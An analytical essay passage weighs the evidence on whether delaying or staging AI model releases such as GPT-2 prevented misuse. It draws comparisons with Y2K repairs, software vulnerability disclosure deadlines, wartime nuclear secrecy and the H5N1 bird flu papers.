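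Other companies also act during the delay. In August 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, it noted in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that several organisations had already built systems that could train a model of that size. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) states that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. *Anthropic's Mythos breaks the cybersecurity myth* (Shapshak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI then announced its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on similar terms. If an attack follows, investigators may not know whose model the attackers used. If no attack follows, several companies' restrictions may have helped prevent one. A medical trial can keep its patients apart, but researchers cannot isolate one model's release from the others.

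Comparing many staged releases with many immediate ones could still mislead us, because developers don't choose at random which models to stage. They tend to stage the ones that worry them. The forum post *Staged release* recommends this, arguing that there is little need to stage small improvements now, but more need once a small improvement could enable catastrophic misuse. Suppose developers stage 100 models, of which 60 are dangerous, and release another 100 immediately, of which 10 are dangerous. With the same chances as before, about 13 of the staged models would show misuse, compared with about 9 of the others. Staging would look harmful even though it cuts the risk from each dangerous model by more than two-thirds. For the same reason, people who have just seen a doctor are on average sicker than people who have not. Holland warns that how cases come to receive a treatment is very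 important.

Whether a staged release worked also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI set no thresholds for GPT-2, so nobody could say afterwards that it had missed them. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about how Anthropic decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need stricter precautions. In one of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that decision.

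Critics can be just as vague when they say that the world has not ended. That would be true after almost any release, including one that led to many thefts from bank accounts.

### The Year 2000 repairs

When precautions against a disaster work, little goes wrong, and the public concludes that the precautions were unnecessary. People who prevent disasters often complain of this, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the amount organisations spent on repairs at around $300 billion, and other estimates go as high as $500 billion. Very little broke on 1 January 2000.

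The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem titled its report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin concluded instead that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems and that most of the money had been wasted. He had argued the same in the press before 1 January 2000, so he was not a neutral judge.

In TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, a cybersecurity director at the technology services firm CGI applies the same argument to AI, using Y2K to warn that successful precautions can make a real threat look exaggerated. That is true, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular threat was exaggerated. To call something a case of the preparedness paradox, we must already know that the precautions worked, which is the point in dispute.

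Y2K is nevertheless an easier case than GPT-2 or Mythos, because programmers could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch an unrepaired program fail. For that one program, this comes close to seeing what happens both with and without the repair. Developers cannot run a similar test to see how an immediate release would affect society.

Countries also prepared to very different degrees. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet Quiggin found that these countries had hardly any trouble either. In defence of the repairs, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Other defenders suggested a kind of herd immunity, in which the countries that did the work also protected those that did not. The CFO's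 argument is fair for Russia but weaker for Italy, a rich country. But Italy had worked on its most critical systems, so its experience is better evidence against checking every office computer than against repairing critical systems.

Hidden failures also made the Y2K outcome harder to interpret. When the Senate committee disbanded, its chairman said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Quiggin cites an official American report that over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the date, and that the public had heard of almost none of them. Both sides can use that figure, because it suggests that the bug was widespread, but also that companies could usually fix it after it appeared without anyone noticing.

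The best test came from forecasts made beforehand. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that about 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began to process dates in the following year. Quiggin argues that since no critical system had failed by late 1999, even at poorly prepared organisations, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This is a good argument because a few serious failures in 1999 would have refuted the sceptics. After 1 January 2000 passed quietly, one defender of the programme claimed in a revised forecast that only 5% of the problems had emerged so far, and listed sixteen more critical dates that year, which also passed quietly.

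Hardly anyone used this evidence. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin observes that everyone claimed victory at the time and that few people have changed their minds since. Neither Australia nor the United States had carried out a serious evaluation. In a reply to readers, he also accepts that the repairs succeeded for large organisations whose critical systems depended on dates. An overall verdict on Y2K therefore leaves out differences between organisations. A staged release could likewise protect banks while doing nothing for a small charity that never installs updates.

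### Can supporters defend the decision whatever happens?

Supporters of staged release can defend it whatever happens. If nothing goes wrong, they take the credit, and if something does, they say they were right to worry. Their opponents argue the same way. A programmer who commented on Quiggin's post complained that the press has a hostile story ready whether or not people prepare for a disaster and whether or not one happens.

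The outcome can still be evidence. But the two sides often make different claims, one about whether the model was dangerous and the other about whether staging helps, and the same event can support one claim while weakening the other.

Using the invented figures again, we can suppose that we don't know whether staging works and give even odds to two possibilities. Either it raises the chance of seeing no misuse from a dangerous model from 30% to 80%, as before, or it makes no difference and the chance stays at 30%. A staged release with no visible misuse raises our confidence that staging works from 50% to about 53%. Visible misuse lowers it to about 26%, while raising the chance that the model was dangerous from 20% to about 85%. So when a staged model is visibly misused, the developer should accept its critics' point that staging now looks less likely to work, and the critics should accept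 that the developer was right to worry.

The example also explains why the argument goes on for so long. About nine times in ten, no one sees any misuse, and that changes our estimate by three percentage points. Seeing misuse would change it more, but the example counts only whether anyone saw misuse, not how bad it was. A staged release could therefore prevent nine-tenths of the harm and still count as a failure.

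A single outcome barely tests the claim that staging makes misuse of dangerous models less likely, although better evidence could still confirm or refute it. A defender of staging might instead say that whatever happened would have been worse without it. If the defender won't accept any evidence about what would have happened otherwise, no number of releases could count against that claim. A critic might say that if nothing terrible happened, nothing terrible was ever going to happen, which is equally safe from refutation.

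Critics can point to a long record of warnings that did not come true. Mint's *Fears of AI-induced armageddon are overdone* begins with seven hackers who told a United States Senate committee in 1998 that any one of them could make the internet unusable in half an hour. Fourteen years later, the defence secretary warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbour". Many harmful attacks have happened since, but no such catastrophe. This is a reason to start with a figure lower than 20% when the next warning comes. However, defenders were repairing software throughout those years, which may partly explain why no catastrophe occurred, as with Y2K.

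Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees the latest warnings as following the same script as thirty years of cybersecurity policy. He cites a report from October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and that they expected one within 6 to 12 months. Unlike most such warnings, this one has a date, so the forecast will have failed if October 2027 passes without such an attack, unless the companies say that their precautions prevented it. That claim would be convincing only if they had stated beforehand how likely they thought the attack was with those precautions in place.

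## What can replicas, leaks and later releases reveal?

The last step of a staged release is a partial test of what the model does when anyone can use it. For GPT-2, that step came in November 2019, nine months after the announcement, so what followed is only an indirect guide to what an immediate release would have done.

Some other events come closer to the early release that never happened. Outsiders copied GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it, people leaked the weights of two later models, and ChatGPT gave the public a much better text generator all at once. None is the comparison we want, but we can partly work out how each one misleads.

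### GPT-2 in everyone's hands

OpenAI said in 2024, more than four years after the full release of GPT-2, that it had not observed significant misuse of the model. By then, any fraudster who wanted GPT-2 could have obtained it. Training a model of its class from scratch cost around $20, by Willison's estimate, and much larger models were free to download.

The most useful evidence comes from roughly the first year after GPT-2's full release. Later years provide little evidence, because a spammer in 2023 had better tools and no reason to use GPT-2.

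How well the result applies to February 2019 depends on how much defences improved over the next nine months. They seem to have improved only a little. OpenAI released its own detector only with the full model, and it was too inaccurate to use alone. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* notes that the big platforms already fought abuse using signals other than the text, such as internet addresses, the timing of posts and the links between accounts. They would have had those methods in February too.

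The public had not become very wary either. In a follow-up survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, many readers who noticed mistakes in GPT-2's articles explained them away because the story sounded plausible. The researchers had no survey from before the announcement, so we can't rule out that readers were even more trusting then. But if defences and readers were much the same in February and November, the quiet after November is a fair guide to what would have happened after an earlier release.

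The timing could still have mattered in other ways. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who remembered people telling him "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the American elections of November 2018. Propaganda does more damage at some times, such as before an election, than at others. Curiosity about GPT-2 also peaked just after the announcement, and talk of misuse on the forums had declined by mid-May. An immediate release would have made the full model available when potential misusers were most interested in it, so the November result may understate the harm a February release would have done.

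There is also a bias in the other direction, because attackers had nine months to practise on the smaller versions, which could have made the November release more harmful than an immediate one. This bias probably mattered less, because OpenAI found that the people who discussed misuse understood little about the technology.

The test also misses harm that nobody notices. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Experimenting with a model doesn't amount to an attack, but it shows that interest extended well beyond the people who discussed the models on open forums.

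### How long did the copies take?

A replica is a better guide to how long a delay kept an ability from outsiders than to the harm avoided.

| Month in 2019 | Who built it | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, up to about the size of the full GPT-2 | Training code and smaller versions; the largest by email request |
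| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | An attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | Not the full-size model |
| August | Nvidia | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Training code only |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | The weights |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | The weights |
| September | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | The largest Grover | The weights |

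On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, two master's students announced that they had done so. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the pair had never worked on language models. They adapted Grover's code and trained their model on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. On most standard texts, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's. According to Shevlane, its results were generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version.

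The students put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate in February. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by letting the training run for more than a month. But Shevlane reports that Google gave the students computing time worth $500,000, and that they wasted most of it on ten versions of the model, the first of which turned out to be the best. They used so much more because they were two beginners who didn't know which attempt would work, whereas the $50,000 covers only repeating the successful one. A criminal gang with no sponsor wouldn't have known which attempt would work either, at least until the students published their method.

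OpenAI withheld the full model for 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November. For the last 75 of those days, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good. Shevlane estimates that an attacker had to wait about four to seven months for something similar, and calls the staged release "a partial success".

The lower end of that range presumably reflects how loosely the Grover team guarded its largest model. The team had trained Grover to write fake news, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The lead author sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after searching for their names on Google. An impostor with a plausible name and a university address might well have got a copy. The lead author had considered misuse, but he believed that the team's detector was an adequate defence and that keeping such models from researchers was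 the greater danger.

The 75 days are also a small test of early release. Something close to the full model was public, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. But few potential attackers may have known about it, because the Google team that supplied the computing power had asked the students to publish quietly. Their release therefore resembled the one OpenAI might have made in February with a dry technical paper and no warnings. This is some evidence that a quiet early release would have caused no trouble, though 75 days is short and nobody was recording what people did with the copy.

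### The student who changed his mind

Leahy's case shows how easily a replica can mislead. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. Google had supplied most of the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000.

Leahy talked for an hour with Jack Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2, and learned more about how propagandists might use it, but he still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much direct harm. He thought it mattered more that AI researchers get used to respecting each other's caution before someone built a truly dangerous model. This convinced Leahy. Six days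 after his first essay, he announced that he would not publish, though he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself.

His copy had the right number of parameters, but according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects the exchanges, it was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already released. So his decision made no difference to misuse, whatever its importance as a precedent. A critic who counted his announcement as the end of OpenAI's head start would also have been wrong by more than two months.

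### Why the copies don't give a clean measurement

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most copies stayed private. A state agency that made its own copy would have been very unlikely to tell OpenAI. The time until the first good public copy is therefore an upper limit on how long a well-funded attacker had to wait, and the true wait may have been much shorter.

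OpenAI also influenced how fast people copied GPT-2. It had published part of the code, which Leahy described as "basically 80% of what you need". It also treated the model as dangerous, which made copying it more attractive to Leahy, who thought it was "much cooler to do something scary". A developer that had said nothing might have kept its lead longer.

But OpenAI's caution persuaded some groups to hold back. Nvidia kept Megatron's weights private to avoid bad publicity, according to Shevlane's source at OpenAI. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and did not publish it. If these groups had ignored OpenAI, attackers might have had a good copy by June.

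Competition between Google and Nvidia also affected the timing. Leahy, the Brown students, and the Grover and Salesforce teams all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google wanted researchers to use its processors, which were for a while the easiest way to train a model of this kind. Nvidia published Megatron's code so that people could train such models on its competing hardware. The six months that OpenAI gained before the Brown copy appeared therefore depended partly on how the two companies marketed their chips, and another developer can't assume that it would get the same delay.

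The copies may have determined when the staged release ended. Publicly, OpenAI said it was completing its plan as a test case, but a senior staff member admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

### What happens when the weights leak?

Developers usually release a model when they think it is safe. In a leak, someone else decides when the public gets the model, without waiting for that judgment. A leak is therefore closer to an experiment than an ordinary release is.

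Solaiman records that Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022. In 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them.

Leaks are most informative about how long a restriction lasts. The students at Brown needed months and a generous sponsor to copy GPT-2, whereas passing on a file takes neither skill nor money. Shevlane found no downloadable model of similar ability before August 2019, so GPT-2 apparently did not leak. OpenAI had shared the larger versions with only a few partners, under a legal agreement, and let some of them generate text without giving them the weights. Meta sent its model's weights to many more people. A developer that wants outsiders to study a model has to accept some risk of a leak, which grows with each recipient.

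The leaks are much less useful for measuring harm. Stable Diffusion's developer intended to publish the weights anyway, so the leak only shortened a brief stage. Meta had not promised to publish LLaMA's weights, so that leak is the better case, but nobody records what people do with downloaded weights. ChatGPT was also publicly available by then, so if machine-written spam increased in spring 2023, investigators could not easily tell whether LLaMA or ChatGPT had caused it.

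We also hear only about leaks that someone makes public, and a thief who wanted LLaMA for fraud would have had good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Did misuse rise when people got access?

A few researchers have measured misuse, or tried it out themselves.

Weiss (2019), in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, tested Zelikman's fear that someone could use a language model to fake public comments. In late October 2019, Weiss used GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 of them to the government's website, 55% of the 1,810 comments the government received. He then asked 108 people, whom he had first trained on easier examples, to tell his comments from real ones. They were right about half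 the time, no better than guessing.

Weiss did this without the full model, which OpenAI published a few days later. His result is strong evidence that one person could fake a public consultation in 2019. It can't show how many people wanted to, and he was a researcher rather than a lobbyist with something to gain.

Hanley and Durumeric (2024), in *Machine-Made Media*, looked for misuse on a much larger scale. They trained a detector and ran it on more than 15 million articles from 3,074 news and misinformation websites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share of articles that the detector classified as machine-written rose by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on misinformation sites. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share rose markedly on misinformation sites and small sites, but not on large mainstream ones. The large sites serve as a rough comparison group, because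 other events in the news that winter affected them too.

The detector's mistakes could make the increase in machine-written articles look smaller or larger than it was. If the true share rose tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, but the detector also flagged 1% of human-written articles, the measured share would rise only about 2.5-fold, from about 1.2% to 3%. If the detector recognises ChatGPT's style better than that of older programs, a website that switched from an older program to ChatGPT would look as if it had just started publishing machine-written articles. The study also doesn't measure how many people read the articles it counts.

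*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began to use a language model. With the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is close to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, which was more propaganda of the same quality. The study's weakness is that the site's operators chose when to adopt the model. If they had already planned to expand, they might have hired writers and published more anyway.

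Research from 2026 has not closed the gap, since the thread counts in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* don't measure attacks.

These studies suggest that ease of use matters a lot. Anyone could download GPT-2 for three years before ChatGPT appeared, yet machine-written articles became much more common on misinformation sites once people could get them by typing a request into a web page. OpenAI had partly foreseen this in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which warned that unskilled people would become a substantial threat once someone built a simple service for producing text in bulk, but said the timing was hard to predict. OpenAI later built such a service itself, with some controls on its use.

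This also limits what we can learn about GPT-2 from ChatGPT, which was more capable and far easier to use. The rise in machine-written articles after ChatGPT's release doesn't show that releasing GPT-2 immediately would have caused a similar rise. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because GPT-2 in February 2019 would have reached mostly people who could write code.

### Was the danger of GPT-2 overstated?

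*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 in a company post as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. OpenAI explained that it had then expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so that being overcautious with weak models was the only way to practise. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account, saying that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it at the time. He also thought the post set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

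Shevlane's interviews support each side on a different point. OpenAI's staff did see the release partly as practice. One said there was "some symbolism" in it, and his senior colleague wanted to change publishing habits years before they mattered. But that colleague expected progress to keep getting faster, which is different from expecting a leap, so Brundage seems to be right about the reasoning. The worry about misuse was also real. The senior colleague described how, in an airport before the announcement, he generated fake news about Brexit on his laptop and was alarmed by how good it was.

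There is fairly good evidence that the danger was overstated, if the danger means widespread fraud and propaganda written with GPT-2 in 2019 or 2020. The full model became public, a nearly equal one had been public since August, and nobody reported a serious campaign that used either. OpenAI was right about what the model could do, as Weiss's experiment shows, but overestimated how many people would take the trouble to misuse it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that he and his colleagues made "some very confident claims" about AI safety and policy. In the passage that Willison quotes, he says people in his field have been poor at predicting the timing, scale and severity of dangers. The propaganda site that Wack and colleagues studied is an example, since the danger arrived about four years later, with a better model.

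Whether the delay achieved much is a separate question from whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Even if the model was dangerous, the delay could have been useless if attackers had quickly made their own copies. Delaying a harmless model could still have been worthwhile as practice for later models.

The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. It kept the full model from determined outsiders for about six months, and in that time defenders built no reliable detector and few attackers showed any skill. The main doubt is about the first weeks, when interest was highest, because no replica or leak shows what people on those forums would have done with the full model in February 2019.

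Staged release achieved more as a practice. Besides the companies that held back models in 2019, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, and Microsoft soon did the same with a 17-billion-parameter model. Google cited safety and bias among its reasons, and Shevlane's source at OpenAI attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about the risks of generated text. But both companies also had commercial reasons to withhold their models, and the source had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

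## What has been learned from measuring delayed disclosure in other fields?

Long before GPT-2, people who found software flaws, physicists who studied uranium and biologists who studied influenza had to choose between publishing at once and waiting. Economists have estimated some effects of delaying disclosure of software flaws, because thousands of flaws have been disclosed at different speeds. They found mainly that disclosure makes vendors repair flaws sooner but also brings attacks forward. Uranium research is a single case, but captured German documents let historians trace part of what secrecy did. For influenza, people still disagree about whether a delay of some months achieved anything.

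### Ninety days to repair a flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or disrupt a computer. Someone who finds a flaw can publish the details immediately, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the program) and publishes later, in the hope that the vendor will have written a repair, or patch, by then. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) describes coordinated disclosure as an accepted best practice that has mostly worked, but that gets harder when many parties have to act.

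A vendor that knows the public is unaware of a flaw may put off repairing it, so many finders set a deadline after which they publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software for flaws, popularised a limit of 90 days. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team's 2021 rule gave vendors up to 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also tell the public about each report within about a week of making it. The team's log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer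 to fix.

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is much like staging by access, because in both a few people learn something dangerous early so that they can prepare. It is far easier to study, because people who find flaws have disclosed some this way and made others public immediately, and public databases record the dates.

### Do vendors hurry when the public knows?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, which ran a public forum for such reports. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others. The journal version,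 *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also concluded that disclosure speeds up patches.

The raw data look less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the team's data went unpatched, and described the curves as at odds with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But this kind of comparison can mislead. If finders go public mainly when they expect a vendor to be slow, public flaws will take longer to patch even if publicity helps. Many flaws also start out private and become public later, so they belong in the private group at first and the public group afterward. Economists can adjust for such differences only if someone recorded them.

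If the estimate of 29 days is roughly right, a vendor warned privately loses some of its head start because it has less reason to hurry. The same could happen in a staged release if the selected users feel no pressure to finish their repairs before the public gets the model.

### Does publishing a flaw bring more attacks?

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) starts with a simple model in which an attacker tries *k* computers at random. If a share *n* of all computers has the flaw and a share *θ* of those has the patch, the attacker can expect *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*) break-ins. With 10,000 attempts, a flaw on 20% of computers and a patch on half of those, the expected number is 1,000. When a flaw is published, more attackers learn about it and attack tools become cheaper, but users also learn that they need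 to take precautions. A patch protects the users who install it, but attackers can study it to find the flaw. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether attacks will rise or fall.

The team used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in is an attack. They picked 328 known flaws at random and counted the attacks on each during nine weeks spread between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and some had a patch. The team first compared the change in attacks on flaws that became public with the change for flaws that stayed secret. Then they ran a regression that also accounted for the decoy's location and the week.

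| Event | Change in attacks per day, simple comparison | Change in attacks per day, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw, without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The vendor patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which also makes it public | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publishing a secret flaw increases attacks, with or without a patch. But they give opposite results on whether patching a flaw that attackers already know increases or reduces attacks. When the team also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, they concluded that patching reduces attacks overall, though attackers respond to the patch at first. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time, which suggests that attackers were learning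 from the patches.

These estimates are fragile because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots mostly catch crude attacks aimed at any computer within reach, and they miss a spy targeting one particular company. The team counted attempted attacks and did not measure the damage they caused.

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra analysed alerts from 960 clients of an American security firm. They found that immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more of the possible targets, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks. Their later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), found no change in the total. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's notes on the paper, the alerts came from 2006 and 2007. Ransbotham and Mitra used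 several statistical models, including one of the risk that a firm suffers its first attack on any given day.

The authors explained in LSE Business Review that, in a log of 2.4 billion alerts, attacks on immediately disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. Attackers give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working, so the early end suggests that defenders also acted faster. The authors said they had measured a trade-off and had not shown whether immediate or delayed disclosure was better.

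Their data couldn't settle that question, because the alerts recorded attempted break-ins but not the resulting losses, and the same number of attacks can do very different amounts of harm. If 1,000 attacks arrive when 10% of the vulnerable computers have a patch, up to 900 can succeed. If 80% have one, only up to 200 can. Immediate disclosure brings forward both the attacks and the patches, and the harm depends on which it brings forward more.

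The finders had also chosen which flaws to publish immediately. Even so, this evidence is much better than any we have for language models. Two research teams with different data both found that disclosure leads to earlier attacks, and the second also found signs that it leads to earlier defences.

### Would the estimates still hold?

All these figures come from a time when attackers needed days or weeks to exploit a patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (May 2026) describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a published patch for the web framework React into a working attack in half an hour. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, the vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others discovered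 and published the same kind of flaw within hours. Anand chose these examples to make a point, so they show how a privately reported flaw can become known to others, but not how often this happens.

Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their rules in November 2026 for this reason. Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security reports that the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws that its Claude models find and 45 for others. Anthropic had assumed that people would write repairs at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but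 it said that "neither assumption holds today".

The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero argues that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one, so it gives every flaw the same deadline. But a serious flaw does more harm if attackers find it, which is a reason to repair it first. Vendors worried that a harsh deadline would make them repair flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones from other sources. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also warned that some vendors might stop trying.

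This objection affects how we should read the estimate of 29 days. If a vendor responds to publicity by moving programmers from one flaw to another, a study that compares flaws will show a faster repair for the public flaw, but the vendor may be no faster overall. Shortening every deadline at once could then achieve much less than the study implies. The problem is probably worse now because there are more flaws to fix. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a count of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

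### What physicists withheld in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep nuclear research from Germany before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace's case study *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats him as a rare example of someone who worked to prevent a technological danger years before it arrived.

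Szilard's first attempt to get other physicists to withhold results failed. In February 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to ask that physicists hold back results on chain reactions. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both then at Columbia University, delayed their own papers. But in April Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Within days, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about uranium. The Columbia physicists saw no point in waiting any longer and published too.

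The second attempt went better. The reactor they had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite was a cheap candidate. In spring 1940, Fermi and his colleagues measured pure graphite's absorption and found it encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi thought this was absurd, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

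In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, almost certainly because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies later sabotaged and bombed. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied troops captured the project's reports at the end of the war, so historians can read Bothe's result and see how his colleagues interpreted it. If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe would have had good reason to doubt his own.

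On this account, the German project rejected graphite because one number went unpublished, but the same records also support a more sceptical view. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials knew pure graphite might work but thought it would be too expensive to produce and that Norwegian heavy water would be cheaper. In early 1942 the army also decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave the project far less money than the Americans spent on theirs. Fermi's figure might have saved the Germans some time on a reactor, but a bomb would still have been a long way off.

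Withholding research can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed from foreign journals that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work, so we can't say how much his letter mattered. OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2 similarly drew attention to the model.

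### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

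The board wanted to keep a recipe away from terrorists and careless laboratories while still letting health officials and vaccine researchers get the details privately. In January 2012, flu researchers paused this kind of experiment to give governments time to discuss safety. The pause was initially set for 60 days but lasted about a year. Nobody set up a workable system for sharing the details only with selected people. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June, including the methods and the mutations.

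The delay therefore kept the details out of print for some months, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference before the board intervened. Supporters of publication said that scientists could now look for the same mutations in wild birds. Critics doubted that anyone could act on such a warning in time, since the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus. Nobody has linked an attack or an outbreak to the papers, but as with GPT-2, this is consistent with what both sides already believed.

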